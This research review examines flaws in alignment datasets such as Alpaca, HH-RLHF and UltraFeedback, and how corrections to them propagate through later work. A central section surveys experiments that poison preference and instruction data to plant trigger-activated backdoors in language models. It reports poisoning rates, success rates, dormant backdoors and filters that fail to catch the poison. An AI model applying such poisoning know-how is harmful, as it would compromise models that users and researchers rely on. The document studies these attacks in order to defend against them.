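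Filtering refusals out of Alpaca makes the data cleaner but may make it a worse stand-in for ordinary data, because those refusals could have kept the model cautious. Qi and colleagues found that adding 250 safety examples to Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5's rate of full compliance from 31.8% to 21.8%. Removing a few hundred refusals could plausibly raise the rate by a similar amount, and every group that reuses the filtered copy will share the error.

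None of Alpaca's peculiar faults is necessary for the effect, however. People wrote Dolly's answers, and training on them weakens refusals about as much.

### Choosing a better control

Researchers use Alpaca as a comparison when they study data they suspect is dangerous. Suppose a model complies with no harmful requests at first, with 30% after training on the suspect data, and with 16% after training on Alpaca. Subtracting the Alpaca result suggests that the dangerous content added 14 points. But part of the 16% may come from features that the suspect data lacks, such as Alpaca's short answers or lists, which would make 14 points an underestimate.

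Fraser and colleagues' experiments suggest a better baseline. They kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but had the original Llama model write new answers, then fine-tuned it on those answers. This reduced the model's safety far less than training on the original answers did. With Dolly's questions, the model became slightly safer after one pass but later became slightly less safe than it had been at the start. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the original answers, not from the questions or from fine-tuning itself.

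If training the hypothetical model on its own answers raised its compliance to 3%, the suspect data would have added 27 points beyond the effect of training itself. To find out how much of that increase came from dangerous content, a researcher would need another control, with harmless answers of the same length and format as the suspect ones.

### How much of the general claim rests on Alpaca

The claim that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals does not depend on Alpaca. Besides the results for Dolly, SAMSum, GSM8K and image instructions, *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety fell after training on maths, film-review sentiment and computer code. The study used Llama 2 and Mistral models and no Alpaca data, and it attributes the drop to forgetting. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in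 a newer model, Qwen3-8B. After training on 5,000 Dolly records, the model's safety score, measured by a reward model, fell from about 5 to below 1. Most of the fall came late in training, after the model's weights had moved far from their starting values.

Kim and colleagues even produced the effect without any training data. As they added more random noise to a model's weights, its refusals disappeared while its general ability declined only slowly. Refusals in at least some models therefore seem vulnerable to many kinds of change.

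Estimates of the size of the effect depend much more on Alpaca and how researchers used it, so a safety loss measured after fine-tuning only on Alpaca is an estimate for that dataset, model and settings. Any claim that fine-tuning inevitably weakens refusals also depends on Alpaca, since fine-tuning on Orca did almost no harm to the same Llama model. Results on summaries, maths and code are better evidence that the effect is general than results on Dolly, because Dolly and Alpaca both consist of general requests and several groups filtered them in the same way.

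## What deliberate poisoning could do to research findings

The flaws in Alpaca, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback described so far are accidents, but someone could also plant one on purpose. Several groups have tested this by poisoning their own copies of public datasets, and models trained on them picked up the planted behaviour, sometimes from a few hundred records. These experiments measured damage to models, so any effect on research findings has to be inferred.

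### Poisoned preference data

An early experiment on HH-RLHF came from Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They simulated a dishonest crowdworker who marks the more harmful answer as better whenever the prompt contains a trigger. They poisoned different shares of the harmless part of the dataset, trained reward models on the result, and measured how often each model gave the safer answer the higher score. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters:

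| Poisoned share | Accuracy on ordinary test pairs | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With 0.5% of the data poisoned, or 212 conversations, the trigger pushed the reward models' accuracy below the 50% expected by chance, while accuracy on ordinary pairs did not fall. Passing the backdoor on to a language model was much harder. When Rando and Tramèr trained language models with PPO on the poisoned reward models' scores, the backdoor generally appeared only at a poisoning rate of about 5%, which they thought was probably impractical for a real attacker.

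DPO seems easier to poison. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on the same part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the triggered answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the average was 2.26 with 0.5% of pairs poisoned at random and 3.43 with 4%. Poisoning only the 0.5% of pairs with the most influence on training gave 3.42, so selecting pairs this way cut the amount of poison needed by a factor of eight. But the most influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, so someone who poisons a public file can't tailor it to every model trained on it.

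In the broadest test, *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 models with DPO on two poisoned datasets. They altered 3% of HH-RLHF so that a trigger would make a model mention a particular company or political subject. Averaged over four such subjects, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. They also poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback to make answers worse. There, the trigger lowered helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points but honesty scores by at most 12. Larger models were not consistently safer.

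Fu and colleagues conclude that even a little poison can change a model dramatically, but their fitted curves suggest that the effect is small at first. For Llama 3 8B and one of the companies, the curve implies that each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the rate at which the model mentions the company by about four. With 0.5% poison, the rate would only double, from 0.06% to 0.12%.

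*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) added records that rewarded false financial news to clean data from UltraFeedback, and trained models mostly with KTO. In multiple-choice tests, the model picked the false claim 34% of the time before the attack. With 100 poisoned records, the increase was already statistically significant, and success reached 73% even when clean records outnumbered poisoned ones by 100 to 1. Adding clean data did little to dilute the poison, which suggests that the number of poisoned records matters more than their share. But the model mostly returned to its original knowledge when it answered in its own words. In a separate test with a fictional animal, it gave the planted answer in only 16% of open-ended replies, even though half of its 10,000 training records were poisoned. A study that used only multiple-choice questions would therefore make the attack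 look much stronger than it is in conversation.

### A backdoor that later training switches off

Many academic projects train a model on an instruction dataset and then on a preference dataset, so poison could enter at either stage. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they used 20,000 Alpaca records and 4,500 refusal examples, and put the poison among the refusals. They then trained the models with DPO or PPO on the harmlessness subset of HH-RLHF.

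Poisoning 2% of the refusals, about 90 records, made the models comply with over 90% of triggered harmful requests after SFT. Clean preference tuning brought that rate close to zero, which seems to show that it removes backdoors. But the results for a small Qwen3 model trained with DPO suggest that the backdoor was only dormant:

| Poisoned share of SFT refusals | Poisoned share of HH-RLHF pairs | Attack success rate |
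|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

With PPO, poison in either stage had little effect by itself, but poison in both stages produced a strong backdoor in the larger models.

### Poison that raises test scores

Models fine-tuned on a poisoned dataset can score higher on benchmarks, so the poison won't necessarily discourage people from adopting the dataset. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on data in which between 2% and 10% of the records were poisoned. They tested three tasks: answering general-knowledge questions, judging the sentiment of tweets, and answering harmless requests that sound risky. In all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, the benchmark score rose and the attack success rate was between 82% and 100%.

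Most of those gains are less impressive than they sound, because in 24 of the 30 combinations the attacker also controlled the test, and the models either trained on material from it or learned a cue planted in it. In the other six, the attacker left the benchmark untouched, and scores still rose by 2 to 37 points, with success rates of at least 92%. None of the 30 combinations used Alpaca, HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback.

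Wu and colleagues tested HH-RLHF separately, using DPO with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence, and the planted behaviour was to speak negatively about it.

| Model | Helpfulness score before DPO | After | Attack success rate before DPO | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 39.4% | 40.4% | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2% | 76.5% | 1% | 7% |

The scores rose even with poisoned pairs in the training data, but the poison may not have caused the rise. The comparison is with the same models before DPO, and training on clean pairs might have raised the scores as much or more. The backdoor was also much weaker than in the SFT experiments, although both models had learned to assign the planted answer a higher probability in nearly all of the poisoned pairs. Each result comes from a single run.

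### When poison would affect an ordinary study

Most alignment studies never test their models with a trigger, so a backdoor that stays hidden without one will hardly affect their results. In Fu and colleagues' main experiments, poisoned models usually scored within two points of a clean model when the trigger was absent. A poisoned copy of HH-RLHF could make models dangerous to users and still give a correct ranking of DPO and SimPO.

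The risk is greater when the trigger occurs in normal test prompts. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, added toxic records written in African American Vernacular English to Dolly-15k, which many researchers use alongside Alpaca. The trained models became more toxic on prompts in that dialect but changed little on the same prompts in standard American English. A group that unknowingly used such a dataset to study bias would find a real difference in its own models, and might wrongly conclude that instruction tuning in general makes models hostile to speakers of the dialect.

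A backdoor can also activate on triggers it was not trained on. Fu and colleagues trained a backdoor to activate when prompts gave the current year as 2024 or 2025, and it also activated for 2026 and 2027, which were not in the training data.

Poison that needs no trigger would threaten ordinary findings most directly. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They then flipped the labels that contributed most to safety training. Flipping 0.5% of the labels, about 510 pairs, lowered the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 83.1 but left its chat score at 89. Flipping 5% lowered the safety score to 71.8, while the chat score rose to 91.3. Random flips at the same rates had almost no effect on the safety score.

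If a model got better at chat as it got worse at safety, this would look like evidence of a trade-off between the two to someone who didn't know about the flipped labels. But these results came from reward models, and Pathmanathan and colleagues found language models much harder to poison without a trigger. Even with carefully chosen pairs, they had to flip 25% of the labels to match the effect of flipping 50% at random.

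### A control that is already poisoned

The following cases of false findings are possible, but they go beyond the evidence above. A group measuring a new backdoor attack might train one model on HH-RLHF with its own poison added and a control model on HH-RLHF as downloaded. It would then give both models harmful requests containing the trigger.

| State of the downloaded data | Poisoned model complies | Control complies | Apparent effect |
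|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60% | 0% | 60 points |
| Already poisoned | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

In the second case, the paper would understate the attack by a third. It could also overstate a defence. If the defence lowered the poisoned model's rate from 60% to 20%, that model would match the control, and the defence would appear to have removed the backdoor.

This can happen only if the existing poison responds to the trigger the group is testing. If the triggers are unrelated, the control would stay near 0%. Researchers reuse published triggers, as they do datasets, to make their results comparable, so an overlap is plausible.

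The error can also go the other way. In the small Qwen3 model that Sanderson and colleagues tested, a little poison in the SFT data halved the share of preference pairs that had to be poisoned for complete success, from 2% to 1%. A group that believed its SFT data was clean would report that poisoning 1% of the pairs was enough on its own. A control trained on clean preference data wouldn't expose the mistake, because clean DPO hides the earlier backdoor. Testing the model before preference tuning would be more likely to reveal the backdoor.

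### Test records and judges from the same source

If someone poisoned a dataset before its makers split it into training and test records, both parts would contain the poison. A model that had learned the planted preference would then score higher on the test because of it.

In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained with 5% poisoned data preferred the more harmful answer in 71.8% of triggered pairs, compared with 26.7% for the clean model. If the test labels for those pairs were also swapped, the poisoned model would score 45 points higher than the clean one on them. If such pairs made up 5% of the test set, they would add 2.3 points to its overall lead, enough to change the order of two similar methods. With 0.5% poison in both the training and test sets, they would add only about 0.15 points, which would almost never matter.

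A poisoned reward model could do more damage as a judge, since it scores every answer in an experiment. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), reward models trained on poisoned pairs strongly favoured the planted kind of answer, even over answers originally labelled as better, although their training data contained no such comparisons. If researchers used such a model to compare training methods, the method that best reproduced the planted content could score highest.

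### Poison that favours one method

Poison can also act as a differential error. Fu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the same poisoned version of HH-RLHF with five methods. These were DPO, SimPO, rDPO, IPO (which is meant to reduce DPO's tendency to overfit) and SLiC-HF (which also learns from pairs). The table shows the average fall in helpfulness and harmlessness when the trigger was present, and how much helpfulness differed from a clean model's when the trigger was absent.

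| Method | Average fall with the trigger | Change in helpfulness without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 12.3 |
| IPO | 22.7 | 21.4 |
| rDPO | 28.6 | 8.9 |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 8.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 28.4 | 9.0 |

Fu and colleagues call IPO the most resilient method because the trigger affected it least, but its behaviour without the trigger changed more than any other method's. rDPO corrects for random label flips, but it gave little protection against flips that always accompany a trigger.

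The changes without a trigger matter more for ordinary comparisons. The change was 3.8 points larger for DPO than for SimPO. If both changes were losses, the poison alone would have given SimPO a 3.8-point advantage, which a paper that never mentioned backdoors could report as an improvement in training. But the published figures don't show whether the changes were gains or losses, and the differences may be partly due to chance in training.

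Other experiments also suggest that the choice of method matters. Hillel and colleagues report that models trained with KTO on the same data about the fictional animal chose the planted claim in 51% or 65% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the wording of the poison, compared with 11% for models trained with DPO. They call the two methods' results comparable, but a gap that large would be a major finding in a paper about robustness.

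Poisoning could distort comparisons between models just as easily. Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers on Llama 3 8B and Qwen-1.5-14B. Qwen was more vulnerable to six of them and Llama to the other two. On Llama, the triggers' success rates ranged from 5% to 97%. If a public dataset contained one of these triggers, everyone who used it could agree on which model was safer, even though a different trigger could reverse the result.

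### Higher scores as a reason to adopt the data

Researchers are drawn to datasets that improve benchmark scores, so more papers would inherit whatever else such a dataset contains. Researchers would also report the improvement as a finding, for example that a certain way of writing or selecting answers produces better models. Later groups might copy that approach even though the gain came from a planted cue.

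Wu and colleagues did not test whether anyone would adopt their data. They also found that adding more poison reduced the gain when the benchmark was clean, so an attacker has to make the dataset less appealing to strengthen the backdoor.

This risk probably applies more to new datasets than to the established three. Researchers choose HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback largely because earlier papers used them, so higher scores would add little to their popularity. Higher scores would do more to attract researchers to a new dataset presented as better than UltraFeedback.

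Rewriting a dataset does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Wu and colleagues had language models paraphrase poisoned test questions, the paraphrasing removed all the rare-word triggers but preserved the topic of artificial intelligence in more than 99% of cases. A derived dataset could therefore keep a backdoor triggered by topic even if every sentence changed.

### The chance of noticing

The simplest check is to read a random sample. Let $p$ be the share of poisoned records, $s$ the chance that a reader recognises a poisoned record, and $n$ the number of records in the sample. The probability of finding nothing is approximately

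$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-ps)^n$$

Binarized UltraFeedback has 61,135 training pairs, so 0.5% of it is about 306 pairs. These are the chances that a check of 500 pairs would miss all the poison:

| Poisoned share | Poisoned pairs | Reader recognises every one | Reader recognises one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 61 | 61% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 306 | 8% | 61% |
| 1% | 611 | 0.7% | 37% |
| 5% | 3,057 | Almost 0% | 0.7% |

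If 0.5% of a dataset's pairs were poisoned, a reader who could recognise every poisoned pair would still need to check about 920 pairs to cut the chance of finding none to 1%. Most groups probably read fewer than 500 pairs before training on a well-known dataset.

Poisoned pairs would be especially hard to recognize in HH-RLHF. Chehbouni and colleagues found in their audit that 44% of the chosen answers in the harmless part were already harmful, so one more pair with a harmful chosen answer would look normal. A reader would have to notice the trigger instead. A program that counts repeated phrases could easily find a trigger that was a fixed phrase, but a topic or tone would be much harder to spot.

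Existing automatic filters do not reliably catch poisoned records. Wu and colleagues tested one that flags unusual wording. When they allowed it to wrongly flag 5% of clean records, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned ones in one task and none in the other two. The poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text, so a filter that flagged unusually predictable records might have worked better.

*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested six defences on a small Llama model after poisoning 10% of its preference data from HH-RLHF. The trigger was a general tone rather than a fixed phrase. Without a defence, triggered requests with new wording produced harmful answers 76% of the time. The best defence reduced this to 53%, and the other five left it at 70% or more. GPT-5.2 became better at finding the poisoned records as the researchers told it more about the trigger, but someone checking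 a public dataset wouldn't have that information.

### How likely an attack is

In all of these experiments, researchers poisoned their own copies of the data, so the results show what poisoning can do but not how often anyone poisons a public dataset.

An attack on the official versions of these three datasets seems unlikely. Their publishers are well known, and the files rarely change. To alter a file after release, an attacker would need access to the publisher's account, and the change would create a new revision that anyone could compare with an older copy. Poison added before release would leave no such trace, but outsiders had few chances to add it to Alpaca or UltraFeedback, which relied on AI models instead of crowdworkers. HH-RLHF was more exposed, because each comparison came from a single crowdworker, who wrote the prompt and chose between the answers. One dishonest worker could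 probably have produced 212 poisoned comparisons, but there is no sign of this in the audits described earlier.

Attackers also have little motive. To distort research by poisoning a shared dataset, an attacker would have to predict which comparisons other people will run. Someone who wants a particular method to look good can more easily pick a favourable dataset or tune the competing methods badly.

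By volume, accidental flaws are a much larger problem than poisoning. The lowest estimate of wrong labels in HH-RLHF, 15%, is 30 times the 0.5% share that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward models. A researcher who gets a strange result from one of these datasets should suspect an accident first. But the number of wrong labels is a poor guide to the harm they do, as the targeted flips of Shi and colleagues showed.

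The history of the accidental flaws, which nobody had tried to hide, weakens another sceptical argument, that thousands of people have used these files and would presumably have noticed something wrong. The audit by Chehbouni and colleagues appeared two years after HH-RLHF, even though reading a few dozen records would have revealed the problem. Song and colleagues were still finding thousands of flawed records in 2026. The faulty scores in UltraFeedback came to light sooner, but only after the Zephyr team had trained on them.

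Slow discovery means poison could remain in a popular dataset for years, but it doesn't make an attack more likely. The risk is probably higher for unofficial copies and new datasets from unfamiliar accounts, where users have no trusted publisher and no older revision to compare with.

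## How far corrections reach

A dataset's maintainers can fix a flaw within days, but the fix doesn't change copies that laboratories have already downloaded, datasets that other groups have built from the flawed version, or papers that reported results from it.

### Versions of UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback had two known flaws: wrong overall scores and prompts that included questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. The first repair, by Argilla, addressed only the scores. Argilla rebuilt the preference pairs before it knew about the benchmark questions, so its corrected data still contained them until a later release.

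Cui and colleagues ran a limited check for leaks, searching for runs of 13 words shared with the test sets, and removed the 48 matching records. They advised researchers to check the data against their own tests before training, which leaves every user to repeat the work. A search for 13-word runs can also miss short questions, such as TruthfulQA's "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?", which has only nine words.

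Hugging Face later fixed the labels in its binarized version and removed the TruthfulQA prompts. Its site keeps every revision of a dataset under a separate ID, so the flawed pairs are still available to researchers who need them to reproduce Zephyr or to measure how much the flaws mattered. A script loads the latest revision unless it specifies an ID. Someone who copies an old training script that specifies a flawed revision will therefore train on the flawed pairs, and someone who reruns a script without an ID may unknowingly train on different data from the original paper.

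Separate cleaned copies add to the confusion. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, a post on one model's Hugging Face page, YodelJudo asked whether the model had been trained on the leaked questions. YodelJudo knew it had been trained on the binarized data, but not whether its makers had filtered out those records first. YodelJudo also asked for a new model trained on a clean dataset and suggested two such datasets, one from Argilla and one from the Allen Institute for AI. Readers can't tell from the word "cleaned" in a dataset's name which flaws were fixed, as Argilla's first repair shows.

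Papers don't always specify which version they used either. Ivison and colleagues, who discovered the TruthfulQA overlap, describe their own training data as "a filtered and binarized form of UltraFeedback". Record counts sometimes help distinguish versions. Three of the papers discussed earlier give 60,908, 60,917 and about 61,100 pairs, which suggests they used different files. Three papers are too few to show how common the problem is, and a count can't reveal a correction that changed labels without removing records.

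### Datasets built from other datasets

Anyone who built a dataset from an early revision of UltraFeedback would have to apply the corrections separately. To find such datasets, researchers need to know which datasets draw on which. *Tracing the Roots*, published in April 2026, maps this as a graph, with a link wherever one dataset contributed to another. It began with 83 text datasets, chosen for their downloads, likes and citations, and traced their sources, for a total of 430 datasets and 971 links.

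Language models did most of the tracing, in four steps for each dataset:

1. They checked that the dataset was available on Hugging Face and had come out after 2020.
2. They collected its documentation, including its dataset card (the description on its Hugging Face page), code repositories, blog posts and papers.
3. Several models read this material and listed the dataset's sources, with the supporting evidence and a level of confidence for each. They had to leave out datasets that the documentation mentioned only as tests or comparisons.
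4. Another model merged the lists, matched informal names to datasets on Hugging Face, and removed impossible links, such as those in which the source was newer than the dataset built from it.

People reviewed the links the models had low confidence in. Each source then went through the same steps, until the search reached datasets that had no known sources or were released before 2020.

The graph can still contain false links, because a language model can generate a false source with high confidence. It can also miss real links that dataset makers didn't disclose. The graph identifies each dataset by name, not by revision, so it can't show whether a derived dataset used its source before or after a correction. A link also doesn't show how many records passed from one dataset to the other, which requires comparing the records.

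The researchers made that comparison for duplicates and found more than 1% redundant records in 17 of the 83 starting datasets. The highest figure was 46.48% for open-instruct-v1, which included material from self-instruct, the project behind Alpaca's seed examples, by more than one route. They counted only exact matches of the request, any accompanying input and the answer, so counting reworded copies would raise these figures.

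Test questions spread in the same way. The study found questions from five benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, in 19 datasets. Caco-1.3M, a maths dataset, contained 37.95% of the problems in the Omni-Math test, although its makers never added Omni-Math directly. The problems came from two other training datasets whose makers had. Checking the names of Caco-1.3M's immediate sources would not have revealed the leak.

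Links can also be easy to overlook when a derived dataset keeps the requests but changes the answers. The instruction mixture that Ivison and colleagues assembled in 2023 contains 100,000 records from FLAN, a large collection of language tasks, and 30,000 from Open-Orca, which adds explanations by a language model to FLAN material. Before light filtering, about two fifths of the mixture therefore came from FLAN, directly or indirectly. Another 20,000 records came from GPT4-Alpaca, which pairs Alpaca's requests with new answers from GPT-4. Those records would inherit an unsafe or garbled request from Alpaca, but not a wrong answer.

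The same mixture also shows how a source can become untraceable. Its largest part is 114,046 records from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. The model Vicuna was trained on such conversations, but its makers never released the exact data. Ivison and colleagues used a reproduction uploaded by an account called "anon8231489123". Anyone who found a flaw in Vicuna's data would have to check separately whether the reproduction shared it.

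### When two datasets count as one

As the example of QHarm and HH-RLHF showed, a second dataset is a weaker check on a finding if it shares a source with the first. How much weaker depends on the overlap. Suppose that a share $s$ of each dataset comes from a common source and the rest comes from unrelated ones. Suppose also that each source shifts the result by a random amount, with the same variance for every source, and that a dataset's effect is the weighted average of these shifts. The correlation between the two dataset effects is then

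$$\rho = \frac{s^2}{s^2+(1-s)^2}$$

The numerator comes from the shared source, and the denominator is the total variance of each dataset's effect. Two datasets with this correlation count as $2/(1+\rho)$ independent ones, by the earlier formula for the effective number of studies.

| Share from the common source | Correlation of the dataset effects | Equivalent number of independent datasets |
|---|---|---|
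| 0% | 0 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 75% | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.0 |

A small overlap does little harm in this model, but with an overlap of three quarters the second dataset adds almost nothing. Real effects won't combine so simply, because a few hundred unusual records can change a fine-tuned model's behaviour far out of proportion to their share of the data, as the experiments on refusals and poisoning showed. Even a small overlap could therefore matter if it contains those records.

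### Face datasets that stayed in use

In 2019, Microsoft and researchers at Duke University each withdrew a popular computer vision dataset after critics objected that the people in the images had not consented. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained face photographs collected from the web, and the Duke dataset, DukeMTMC, contained surveillance video of people on campus.

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined 946 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC, a third face dataset, or a derivative of one of them. In a sample of about a fifth of the citing papers, those published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. This suggests roughly 270 and 365 uses in the year after the withdrawals. The true numbers are probably higher because the list of derivatives was incomplete.

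Most papers that used DukeMTMC data after its withdrawal got it from derived datasets. In an earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same researchers reported at least 135 such papers. According to *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020), 116 of them used derived datasets. A warning sent only to users of the original dataset would therefore have missed 86% of these papers.

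Copies of MS-Celeb-1M kept circulating after Microsoft removed it. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) reports that someone uploaded the dataset to a file-sharing site less than two months later. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) concludes that researchers have little control over a dataset once they have released it openly.

Poor communication probably contributed to the continued use of the data. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed its dataset because "the research challenge is over", and a creator of DukeMTMC apologised in the university's student newspaper. Neither dataset's official page had an instruction to stop using the data, so some researchers who continued may not have known anything was wrong.

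Peng and colleagues recommended clear withdrawal notices and permanent identifiers for datasets, and suggested that conferences require authors to check whether their data had been withdrawn. Luccioni and colleagues proposed a central directory of withdrawn datasets and a standard report on each withdrawal, covering the reasons, the derivatives affected and how to appeal.

There is little evidence on how well such measures have worked. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier count. Use may have fallen, but the two counts may be based on different search methods, and neither covers research papers.

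These datasets disappeared because of how their makers had collected the images, so their continued use doesn't mean that the resulting papers were wrong. CIFAR, a pair of widely used sets of small images, is a closer parallel to UltraFeedback. Up to 10% of its test images had duplicates in the training data. The researchers who discovered this released a corrected version called ciFAIR, but Luccioni and colleagues report that researchers kept using the original.

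### Misidentified cells in biology

Biologists have struggled with a similar problem since the 1960s. They experiment on cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory, and they share these lines with other laboratories. The first human line to grow indefinitely was HeLa, taken from the cancer patient Henrietta Lacks in 1951. *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* describes how laboratories exchanged cells informally in the early years, often in thermos flasks, with no standard names. HeLa cells can contaminate another culture and outgrow the original cells. In 1967, the geneticist Stanley Gartler showed that they had replaced 18 supposedly different lines. Many colleagues reacted with disbelief and resentment.

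Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, estimated how much of the published literature is affected by misidentified cell lines. They took 451 such lines with no known genuine stock and searched for papers that named one in the title, abstract or keywords, or cited the paper that introduced it. They found 32,755 articles, and estimated that other papers had cited these about 500,000 times. Up to 10% of the articles may have been false matches, but the search also missed papers that named their cells only in the main text. The affected articles made up a little under 0.8% of the literature on cells.

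Researchers often kept using cell lines after an error was discovered. ALVA-31 was thought to be a new prostate cancer line until 2001, when it was found to be identical to an older line called PC-3. Of the 22 papers that mentioned ALVA-31 after that, 20 used the cells and only two mentioned the problem. In one study, researchers repeated an ALVA-31 experiment on PC-3 to rule out an effect peculiar to one type of cell, not knowing that they were testing the same cells twice. An alignment researcher might make a similar mistake by testing a method on two datasets with the same source.

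Biologists responded with genetic tests, a public register of misidentified lines, and requirements from some journals and funders. Horbach and Halffman found that the yearly number of affected papers did not fall after a standard genetic test became available in 2001. *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines* reports, from a January 2024 search, that the number of papers using eight lines meant for studying a cancer of the upper throat kept increasing after the official announcement that HeLa cells had contaminated those lines. Citations of those papers also kept increasing.

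Compulsory checks seem to work better than announcements. *Cell line authentication* describes three years of checks on 747 manuscripts before peer review. About 65% arrived without valid proof of the cells' identity, and their authors had to supply it. The checks found 216 misidentified cell lines, 5.2% of the cell lines in the manuscripts. A public database lists more than half of the 216 as misidentified with no known genuine stock, so looking up the names alone might have caught many of them.

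Checking a dataset should be easier than checking a cell line. A laboratory has to test living cells, which can become contaminated later, whereas a computer can compare two files exactly in seconds. But this works only if researchers kept the file they used or recorded its revision.

### Finding the affected papers

How easily a correction can reach a paper depends mainly on what the paper states about its data:

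| What the paper states | What a reader can work out after a correction |
|---|---|
| Revision code and any filtering | Whether the flawed records were in the training data |
| Dataset name and download date | Usually the revision, if the authors used the latest one |
| Dataset name and number of records | Sometimes the revision, but not if only labels changed |
| Dataset name alone | Only that the paper may be affected |

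Stating the revision takes one line, and training software could record it automatically. Authors who use a derived dataset would also need to state its sources and their revisions, which they may not know. A revision code alone doesn't help if the publisher deletes the repository, so authors should also keep a copy of the file or publish its digital fingerprint (a short code computed from its contents). The licence may not allow them to share the data itself.

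Searchable records of dataset use would make it possible to find the papers that used a given dataset. Peng and colleagues found that none of the 38 face datasets they examined had a permanent identifier, and that only six of 60 sampled papers gave a web address or similar information for the data. In 42 of 446 cases, they could not work out which dataset a citation referred to. Searching by citation also produces many false leads. Only 65% of the sampled papers citing MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives used them, and only 41% of those citing DukeMTMC used it.

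Horbach and Halffman suggest naming cell lines in abstracts or keywords, where a search can find them. Alignment papers could do the same with dataset identifiers. Researchers could then use these identifiers and a graph of dataset ancestry to list the papers that used the flawed dataset or one of its descendants. *OpenDataArena* (2025) already offers a public tool for exploring dataset ancestry, but it would still need links to papers and revisions.

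Tracing older papers requires people to read them, but the work is manageable. HH-RLHF has just over 1,000 citations by the count given earlier, about as many papers as Peng and colleagues examined. Assuming ten minutes per paper, 1,000 papers would take one person about 170 hours. A dataset with many descendants could take several times longer.

### Notices and who should write them

Dataset cards are the obvious place for a warning. A useful warning would list the affected revisions and records, describe the fault, and name any known derived datasets that contain it. A note like "Fixed some labels" is too vague to help the author of an earlier paper decide whether to repeat an experiment. Many researchers load data through a script and never open the card, so the loading software should show the warning as well.

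Maintaining these notices takes time. Dataset makers told Peng and colleagues that creating datasets already gets too little recognition, and they feared that having to maintain the data for years would discourage people from sharing it. Hugging Face or conference organisers could take on some of the work, but someone would have to pay for it and settle disputes. Because preference labels are judgements, a maker may reasonably reject an outsider's correction.

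Notices on papers are more sensitive. Horbach and Halffman oppose automatic retractions, partly because some researchers had written more than a hundred of the affected articles and the mistakes were almost always honest. They prefer a short statement beside each article giving the cells' true identity, so that expert readers can judge the consequences. This seems right for datasets too, since an error that affects all the training methods in a comparison can leave the comparison intact. But if every paper that used UltraFeedback carried a warning, readers might start to ignore the warnings, so each one should specify which results could change.

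### Re-running the results that matter

Only a new experiment can show whether a correction changes a finding. The simplest design is to train models with the same two methods on the old and corrected revisions, using the same settings and several random seeds, and measure how much one method's lead over the other changes. Each seed requires four training runs.

Small changes are expensive to detect. If a single model's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the four runs vary independently, the change in the lead has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ seeds. For $\sigma$, a reasonable guess is the 2.7 points that Cho and colleagues measured on AlpacaEval 2. The costs below assume that each run takes ten hours on an Nvidia H100 chip at three dollars an hour:

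| Seeds | Training runs | Standard error of the change | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 3.1 points | $360 |
| 10 | 40 | 1.7 points | $1,200 |
| 30 | 120 | 1.0 point | $3,600 |

With three seeds, a researcher could detect a change of about six points but not a change of one or two. Re-running 20 influential comparisons with three seeds each would take 240 runs and cost about $7,200, plus evaluation and researchers' time. *OpenDataArena* completed more than 600 training runs on over 120 datasets, so one well-funded group could manage the 240 runs. Using 30 seeds for all 20 comparisons would take 2,400 runs and cost $72,000.

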